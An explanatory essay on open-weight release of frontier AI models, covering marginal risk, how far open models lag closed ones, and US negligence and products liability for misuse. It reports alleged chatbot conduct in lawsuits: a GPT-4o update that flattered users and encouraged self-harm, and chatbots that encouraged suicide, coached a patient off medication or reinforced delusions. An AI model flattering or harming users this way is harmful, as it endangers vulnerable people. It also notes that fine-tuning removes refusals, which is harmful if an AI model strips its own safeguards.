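# Should Frontier AI Models Be Open-Sourced? Liability, Publication Norms and Business Models

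## What does a developer decide when it releases a model's weights?

A large AI model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running an enormous amount of text, images or worked tasks through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The trained model's abilities, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw in a web browser, depend on these weights. Anyone who has the file, a fairly short program to run it and enough computing power has a working copy of the model.

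People who have a model's weights can also train it further. This fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the work that went into the original model. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records, and someone else might use the same technique to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. So the developer of a new frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its day) decides whether to let people only use the model or to give them the weights, which they can then change.

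### Degrees of openness

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests and receive answers. Under structured access, the developer also keeps the weights but lets selected or monitored users work with the model, sometimes with extra privileges for testing. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. For a model to be open source in the strict sense, the developer must also release the code and enough information about the training data for a competent outsider to rebuild the model.

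Many people say "open source" when they mean open weights, but the two are very different. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplies the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full openness is rare but possible. A Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

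The Chinese company Z.ai went through most of this range with a single model in August 2026. On 14 August it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, which gave outsiders a rough idea of what it could do. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners then evaluated the model. During this stage of structured access, Z.ai could still have altered the model or shelved it. Z.ai then released the weights, and anyone could copy GLM-5.3, run it privately and fine-tune it. A strict open-source release would add the training code and an account of the data. That last step matters a great deal for science but much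 less for misuse, because anyone with the weights already has the model's capabilities.

### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosting services to remove the old one. This would have deterred casual users, but it would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

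The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, good or bad. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Nobody can monitor a model running on private machines in this way. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers therefore struggle to measure the spread and effects of open models. As a result, much of the argument over whether past releases did more good than harm is based on little evidence.

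Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model privately can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse, and fine-tuning can undo them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that technical protections for open-weight models remain immature, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better than protections added later, at least for complex technical knowledge. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, because the skills for attacking and defending a system overlap heavily.

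Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, get past safeguards about half the time. But the host of a closed model can notice and fix these failures, or shut the model off if the fixes don't work.

### The early case against, and the case for

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early argument from these facts against opening the most capable models. They disputed the analogy with ordinary open-source software, where openness tends to help defenders more than attackers because many people look for bugs, someone writes a fix, and most users install it. They argued that opening highly capable models tends to help attackers more, because finding a flaw takes a lot of time and money, the fix may not work, nobody can make downstream users adopt it, and malicious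 users have every reason to keep the flawed version. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness by safer means, such as structured access for researchers and auditors.

They concluded only that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to open, at least at first, and might become safe to open later as society grew more resilient. They conceded that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that dangerous. Events have since strengthened their argument about capability. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders.

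The claim that openness favours attackers is more contested. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points seem right, and whether openness helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly defenders can update their systems.

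Supporters claim other benefits besides defence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists many of them. AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and has no obvious reason to favour open ones. An organisation can run an open model privately, without sending data to the provider. It can adapt the model to its own task, and no supplier can change or withdraw the version it uses. Outsiders can examine the model directly, and some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety studies that followed the 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Another argument is that when anyone can host a capable model, a few large firms have less power over prices and over who gets to use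 AI. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Releasing a model that could help a criminal may do no damage, because the criminal may already have something as good. The same model can therefore pose a high or low marginal risk depending on when it is released.

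The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on what people can already download. When Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the model was the strongest open one for hacking on the index Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, while also helping defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so their judgment deserves somewhat less weight, though Barry's ranking supports the premise that nothing as good was available to download. If a second company had published an equally skilled model a month later, it would have added very little, because anyone who wanted that ability could already download GLM-5.3.

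The difficult part is deciding what counts as "already available". Hosted models with similar or better hacking skills existed before GLM-5.3, but they had safeguards and monitoring. The marginal risk of the open release is large if those models are not counted as available to criminals, and smaller if they are. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come close enough to Anthropic's model that restricting it no longer mattered. This was premature, because a month later the British and American testing bodies still found the newest open contender, Kimi K3, well below the best closed models at hacking.

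The comparison should also include price, because a release that makes nothing new possible can still make an old attack cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. AISI calculated the cost of solving tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. It was $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How far behind are open models?

If so much depends on what is already available, it helps to know how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap as the time between an open model and the first closed model that did as well, and the result varies with the test they use.

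Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one general index. AISI runs its own hacking tests, which consist of 70 short tasks and some simulated company networks. Mozilla starts from data by METR, a research nonprofit that rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

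| Date | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
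| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Raschka's figure depends on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

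It is hard to find a steady trend in these gaps. AISI measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, then found that it had narrowed. Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, closer than several later flagships.

The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models towards them. CAISI's longer estimate fits this pattern, since two of its nine benchmarks were private. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they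 didn't release. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before anyone can download the same abilities. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but users remain exposed until they receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

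Downloading a model is also easier than running it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* uses Mozilla's data to show that the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the overall leader, and the best one for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. The hardware needed to run the stronger models is a real obstacle for a hobbyist, but a much smaller one for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

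### The developer's interest and everyone else's

Most of the benefits and harms of releasing a model's weights fall on people other than the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would bring the developer $50 million in new business and save other people $200 million, but cause $400 million of expected harm to strangers, of which courts would make the developer pay $20 million. The developer would gain $30 million, while society as a whole would lose $150 million. A developer can also have reason to keep a model closed when releasing it would benefit society. If a release would be worth $200 million to others and do $20 million of harm, but cost the developer $100 million in lost subscriptions, the developer would keep the model closed and society would forgo a net gain of $80 million.

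Liability law determines how much of the harm from a released model the developer must pay for. That is hard to settle for open models, which different people in different countries have often modified several times before anyone gets hurt. The business model determines whether giving away weights brings in money elsewhere or removes a source of revenue. Publication norms influence developers through reputation and conscience. Seger and colleagues observe that many AI researchers hold openness as a deep professional value, but norms can also favour caution, as with staged release, where a developer publishes in steps and watches what happens in between. Outsiders have difficulty telling these motives apart. A company that cites safety when it keeps its best model closed may well be sincere, but it is also protecting its revenue.

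Competition skews a developer's private calculation further toward release. A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model within a few months can truthfully say that its own release adds only those few months of risk, and that waiting would lose users to the rival. The rival can say the same. Each release then looks nearly harmless on its own, while the capabilities that anyone can download keep growing.

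## Can the developer of a downloaded model be sued when someone misuses it?

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes away its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The staff lose access to a patient's records, give her the wrong drug, and she dies. Her family could sue the attacker, who is probably anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. They could also sue the hospital for poor security, or the company that published the weights, which is easy to find and may have a lot of money.

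An American court would decide that last suit mainly under tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. Judges have made most of these rules, state by state, and the rules apply to new technologies without a new statute. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her death, and that the attacker's crime did not break the chain of causation.

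### Duty

The family starts with an advantage because, under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. (The Restatements are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. They are not binding, but courts often follow them.) Pointing out that it gave the model away would not help the developer much. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea that open-source developers deserve special treatment to a discredited immunity for charities, and argues that ordinary tort law requires generous people to take care like everyone else.

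However, courts recognise a duty to avoid harm that is purely financial or emotional, rather than physical, only in narrow circumstances. If the attacker had used the model to empty bank accounts, the account holders might have no negligence claim against the developer, no matter how careless it had been. Much cybercrime causes purely financial harm like this. In the hospital case, the family's claim is therefore stronger than the hospital's claim for lost income.

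Judges can also rule before trial that a whole class of defendants owes no duty. They do this when they think liability would disrupt ordinary life too much. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), for example, the California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to keep workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families.

Sales of cars and guns are the standard examples when the worry is what a customer might do. A comment to section 19 of the Restatement concedes that a dealer can foresee, in a general way, that some buyers will drive recklessly or shoot someone. But these are ordinary, socially accepted trades, and the comment's drafters thought it troublesome to let juries decide, shop by shop, whether the seller should have screened its customers. Courts have held that car dealers need not even check that a buyer has a driving licence. (Gun sellers have also had a federal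 statute shielding them from most such suits since 2005, so recent gun cases reveal less about the judge-made rule than older ones do.)

*United States v. Stevens* reached the opposite result. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida, died in 2001 after someone sent anthrax through the post. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory with lax security. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever holds such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The ruling meant that the claim could not fail for lack of a duty, but the court did not find that the Army had been careless.

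Ramakrishnan concludes from such cases that courts often decline to make an exception for criminal misuse when the defendant possessed something dangerous, a thief or insider got hold of it, and the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

Open release doesn't fit either comparison very well. Unlike the laboratory, which tried to contain its anthrax, an open developer deliberately gives the model to everyone. But most people who download a model have a good use for it, and almost nobody has a good use for anthrax. The model's capabilities probably matter most. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet, and thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply for having made the theft possible. That case is close to the car dealer's. A model that the developer's own tests show can guide a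 novice through making a pathogen is much closer to the anthrax. A frontier model may fit both descriptions, and a judge would have to decide which one governs the claim.

Some people in the industry think that the developer of a general model should never be liable for what others do with it. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that only specific applications should give rise to liability. Ramakrishnan rejects this as a matter of existing law as well as policy, though he leaves open how far the duty should reach. For deaths from a capability that the developer knew about, the general rule and *Stevens* both seem to favour him. Z.ai, for instance, having warned about GLM-5.3's hacking skills before releasing it, could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen a hack. (A plaintiff would still need an American court with power over a Chinese company, and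 then a way to collect the money.)

### Breach

If the developer owes a duty, the jury decides whether it took reasonable care. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. They are given no formula, but lawyers use one to think about what "reasonable" means. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Under Hand's test, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

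Here is how that might work for an open release, with invented numbers. A developer is about to publish a model, and there is a 0.5% chance that the release will enable $4 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. Tests would cost $5 million and would halve the risk if the developer fixed the problems they found. Skipping the tests is careless because they would prevent $10 million of expected harm for $5 million.

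Even after the tests, $10 million of expected harm remains. Whether the developer may release the model at all then depends on the benefits of releasing it. Suppose those benefits are worth $60 million to other people.

| Choice | Benefit to others | Expected harm | Cost of tests | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without tests | $60 million | $20 million | none | $40 million |
| Release after tests | $60 million | $10 million | $5 million | $45 million |
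| No release | none | none | none | none |

Releasing the model after the tests is reasonable. If the harm, which then has a 0.25% chance, still occurs, the developer has not been negligent and the victims bear the loss. Releasing it without the tests is careless, even though this also does more good than harm on balance, because the tests are cheap and would have increased the net benefit. If others gained only $8 million, releasing the model after the tests would also be careless, unless the developer's own gains made up the difference.

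A plaintiff's lawyer would also propose other precautions, most obviously keeping the weights and offering the model through an API. Suppose hosting would cut the remaining expected harm from $10 million to $2 million. If it would also reduce the benefit to users by $30 million, because they need to run the model privately or study its internals, open release is still reasonable. If it would reduce the benefit by only $5 million, open release is careless. So a jury might have to decide how many of the benefits of openness structured access can deliver.

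The probability in Hand's test should include only the risk that the release adds, so a developer whose model adds little risk needs to take fewer precautions.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, thinks the decision to release a model cannot be negligent when there was no further precaution to take, since a court could not name anything the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company is negligent if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites an English case about cricket balls flying out of a ground, in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play there without substantial risk to others, they should not play there. These cases show that going ahead can itself be negligent. But "too harmful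 for anyone" is a very high bar, and a model with millions of satisfied users would rarely meet it. A claim about skipped tests or missing safeguards seems much easier to win than a claim that the developer should not have released the model at all.

In a real trial nobody knows the exact probabilities, so both sides argue from what other developers do. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm that a radio would have warned them about, even though few tugs carried radios. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same principle to AI. Because American courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common, voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, may carry legal weight even though they were never enacted as law. Before OpenAI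 published gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could do with it. If enough developers run tests like this, a lawyer could cite the practice as evidence that a developer who didn't was negligent.

A company's own documents can serve the same purpose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. Her parents' lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models' behavior. The Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives less weight to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection that Wan needed. The allegations remain unproven.

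A developer that tests its model thoroughly for safety and publishes the results has good evidence of care. But it has also created a record that it knew about the danger, which a plaintiff can use to seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages companies from looking for risks.

### Cause

The family must next prove that the attack would not have happened without the release. This may be the hardest step in a case about open weights. Without a host's logs to search, the family may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if they can prove which model it was, the developer can reply that the attacker would have downloaded a rival's model instead, which may well be true when several equally good models are available.

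Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement gives developers a selfish reason to choose open release over an API, even though it is riskier, because victims will find it harder to trace the harm to the developer. Under negligence law, the developer must weigh this against the chance that a jury will find open release careless.

The plaintiff must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the harm. In the earlier example, the developer skipped $5 million of tests that would have halved the risk of disaster. If the disaster happens, there is exactly an even chance that the tests would have prevented it. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so an even chance falls just short. On a strict reading, the developer owes nothing even though it was plainly careless.

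Courts often avoid results like this by relaxing the burden of proof, especially when the defendant's carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after government doctors prescribed too high a dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, a plaintiff in the even-chance case could probably reach a jury.

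California's courts went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. A victim who cannot tell which of five open models an attacker used might ask for the same treatment, but the comparison looks weak because every manufacturer's DES was the same compound, while open models may differ in which attacks they can carry out. Few courts have extended *Sindell* beyond DES.

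Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant can still be responsible for harm from someone else's deliberate crime if the likelihood of that crime is one of the things that made the defendant's conduct negligent. A developer that was careless because it ignored the risk of hacking therefore cannot rely on the argument, long made by defendants, that such a crime breaks the chain of responsibility.

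The developer's best precedent may be *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing. Victims sued the manufacturer of the fertilizer used in the bomb, and a federal appeals court held, among other things, that the company could not have foreseen this use. Frontier developers would struggle to make the same argument. Many of them publish reports on how much their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which makes it difficult to call those uses unforeseeable.

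In a longer chain, the developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, a second person removes the refusals and uploads the altered version, and a third person misuses it. Ramakrishnan considers such a chain in which the model defames someone, and is much less sure that the original developer should pay. He notes that such claims might make open development prohibitively expensive. But a developer that relies only on removable safeguards has reason to expect them to fail. It would be better off with evidence that it tested the model with the safeguards removed.

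The developer has a stronger defence when whoever modifies the model is reputable. If a university takes a sound model, fine-tunes it badly for diagnosing rare diseases and harms a patient, the patient's claim is against the university, unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

### Products liability and the commercial motive

People hurt by a faulty car or a contaminated drug usually rely on products liability, the law on defective products. Some of it is strict, meaning the injured person can win without proving that anyone was careless. It would be an attractive alternative for someone hurt by a model, but it may not cover openly released models.

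One difficulty is that a model may not count as a product. Products liability law developed around physical goods, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed products liability claims over some features of social media platforms, while a state judge in California held that the platforms are not products.

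The other difficulty is that a developer who publishes weights is not selling them. Under section 1 of the products volume of the Restatement (Third), liability falls on those who are in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Section 20(b) also covers commercial distributors who provide a product without selling it, including those who do so to promote some other commercial activity. For example, it covers a company that gives out free shampoo samples in the hope of selling more shampoo.

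A developer's reason for releasing a model can determine which law applies. Ramakrishnan thinks it is arguably, though not certainly, a commercial distribution when a cloud company publishes a model in the hope that people will rent its computers to run it. If a developer has no commercial motive, he thinks products liability almost certainly doesn't apply, which leaves the injured person with a negligence claim. The same injury could therefore fall under different rules if the model came from a cloud company rather than a public research consortium like the Swiss one, even if the two models were equally dangerous. An internal memo about winning cloud customers could become important evidence.

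The type of claim affects who has to prove what. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the developer was careless. In a California design-defect case, once the plaintiff shows that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody can measure a model's risks and benefits well, which side has the burden of proof could decide the case.

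Products liability applies to every business in the chain of distribution, so a company that sold access to a defective downloaded model could be liable alongside the original developer. A developer that supplied only a non-defective component has some protection. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the makers of non-defective parts liable for harm from products that others had built with them, partly because no manufacturer could insure against harm from every product its parts might end up in.

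Products liability may be less helpful to victims of misuse than it sounds. One common test is whether the product was less safe than its consumers would expect. In the Oklahoma City case, the victims' product claim failed because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a model that competently carries out a criminal's instructions works as its user expects. Someone who got dangerous medical advice from the model would have a much better product claim than the family of the patient in the hospital.

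Two other kinds of strict liability look even less promising under current law. Employers must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and some scholars would treat AI systems similarly. But a model that strangers run for their own purposes is no longer acting for its developer. Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, but they have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, rather than those who sell or distribute them.

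### What a licence can do

Developers usually publish weights under a licence, and many licences offer the model "as is". The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, disclaims all warranties and limits the developer's liability for damages. These terms can protect the developer against claims from people who accept the licence. A start-up that loses its customers because the free model behind its product failed will probably have to bear the loss.

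Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares these terms to the disclaimers that manufacturers once attached to ordinary goods. Buyers couldn't negotiate those either, and in the mid-twentieth century American courts largely stopped letting manufacturers use them to escape liability for injuries. Software companies have so far kept the protection of their disclaimers. But if a court decided that a model was a product and its release a commercial distribution, section 18 of the products Restatement would prevent a disclaimer from defeating a claim for physical injury from a new product. The developer's commercial motive might then also make its "as is" clause unenforceable, at least when users are hurt.

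A licence does not affect the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The patient in the hospital did not download the model, accept its licence or receive anything from the developer, so her family can sue as if the licence did not exist.

Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as hacking or weapons development. The Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions, but Meta attached a policy to its Llama models. Users who break such a policy lose their right to use the model, and the developer can sue them. Meta's licence also requires users to cover the company's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. That promise could be valuable if the user is a bank, but it is worthless if the user is an anonymous criminal.

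In a negligence case, an acceptable use policy could help either side. It is only weak evidence that the developer took care, because the developer of a downloaded model cannot see who is breaking the rules. The policy could also help the plaintiff show that the developer foresaw the misuses it lists.

### What courts have decided so far

The leading American cases are about chatbots that companies host themselves. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had been having long, sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that software is not a product. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status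 as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. She also said that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation with a stake in the answer, criticises her analysis of that point as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. If the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce, many negligence claims would fail too.

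*Garcia* never reached a verdict. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finish the settlement or reopen the case. According to the think tank AEI, the settlement left undecided whether a chatbot is a product or a service, how to prove that it caused a suicide, and whether its output is protected speech. The trial judge's earlier refusal to dismiss the case does not bind other courts, so *Garcia* is useful to plaintiffs mainly as an example.

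In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. In a classic claim of breach, they also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, and it disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that the chatbot told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

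In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's courts and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. In April a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit over two deaths, a procedural ruling covered in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026.

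The suits closest to the hospital example concern harm that a *user* did to someone else. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several. One was filed after a man in Connecticut killed his mother; ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. In another, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that the gunman discussed his plans with ChatGPT and that it either failed to recognise the threat or was never properly designed to. A ruling in any of these cases on whether OpenAI owed the victim a duty would matter a great deal to open developers.

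A ruling against OpenAI would not settle whether open developers are liable, because much of the argument against OpenAI depends on what a host can see and do. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a woman who sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she said was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked and hand over his chat logs. With a downloaded model, there would have been no account to lock and no logs to hand over. Joshi also could not fault an open developer for missing warning signs in conversations it never received. She would have to argue that it was careless to publish the weights at all, or to do so without more testing.

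## Should open release reduce a developer's liability?

American negligence law has no special rule for open developers. Legislatures could exempt them from some claims or instead hold developers strictly liable, even when they had been careful.

### Control

Open weights split control of a model among several parties. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. He founded Drupal, a free program for building websites. If someone runs a fraudulent site on Drupal, he holds the fraudster responsible, not the people who wrote Drupal. Likewise, a company that builds a product on an open model decides what data the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. If a shop lets an AI agent delete customer records without approval and the agent deletes the wrong ones, the shop could have prevented the loss most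 easily.

This seems right, and it would spare open developers many claims. But Buytaert lists testing and the decision to release among the things a developer controls. He also accepts that, for a model that made catastrophe much easier, the release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control, though as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous. He also draws a comparison with bars. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if he later causes a crash, even though it has no control over his car.

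Andrew Ng's version of the argument protects developers more. In a 2024 essay for Time, he compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He adds in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed that year. Academics who supported the bill replied in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that makers of other technologies often have to test their products before releasing them.

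Ng's comparison is a good argument against holding a developer liable for every misuse. Ramakrishnan rejects Ng's overall position but agrees with him about ordinary capabilities. For example, he thinks a developer whose model makes it easier to send emails shouldn't be liable just because a criminal used it to spread malware. The comparison is weaker when the developer has been careless with a dangerous model. A bomber can buy a motor anywhere, and the motor is not the hard part of making a bomb, but a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack supplies the expertise that most would-be attackers lack.

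A developer's lack of control over a model after open release doesn't settle whether it was careless beforehand. The developer might argue that it can't be blamed for failing to build permanent safeguards, since this is impossible in a model that anyone can modify, but it chose to release the model in that form. Similarly, a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake can't control the car once it starts rolling, but could have prevented this when parking. Giving up control of a model can still be reasonable, because people can't otherwise run it privately or study its internals.

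### Volunteers and donors

Even a developer that would win a lawsuit has to pay for a lawyer. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma warn in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that small teams often lack the money or insurance to survive litigation, so a broad liability rule could leave the field to large companies. Judges can dismiss weak claims early, as Ramakrishnan suggests they often should, but a student who released a fine-tuned model for free might give up defending the case long before a judge rules.

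In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) argues that AI companies should generally be liable only when they are at fault, and that non-commercial, fully open-source systems should be exempt altogether. Wu accepts that open-sourcing may lead to more misuse, but thinks encouraging an open ecosystem is worth that risk.

This exemption would cover very few frontier models, since hardly any are open source in the strict sense and most of the leading open developers are companies. The Swiss consortium's national model might qualify. The student probably wouldn't qualify if the underlying model came from a company that kept its training data secret. But a rich foundation could publish a model that helped people make pathogens, along with all its data and code, and owe the victims nothing. Wu's criteria are the developer's motive and the completeness of the release,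 and neither is a good measure of how dangerous the model is.

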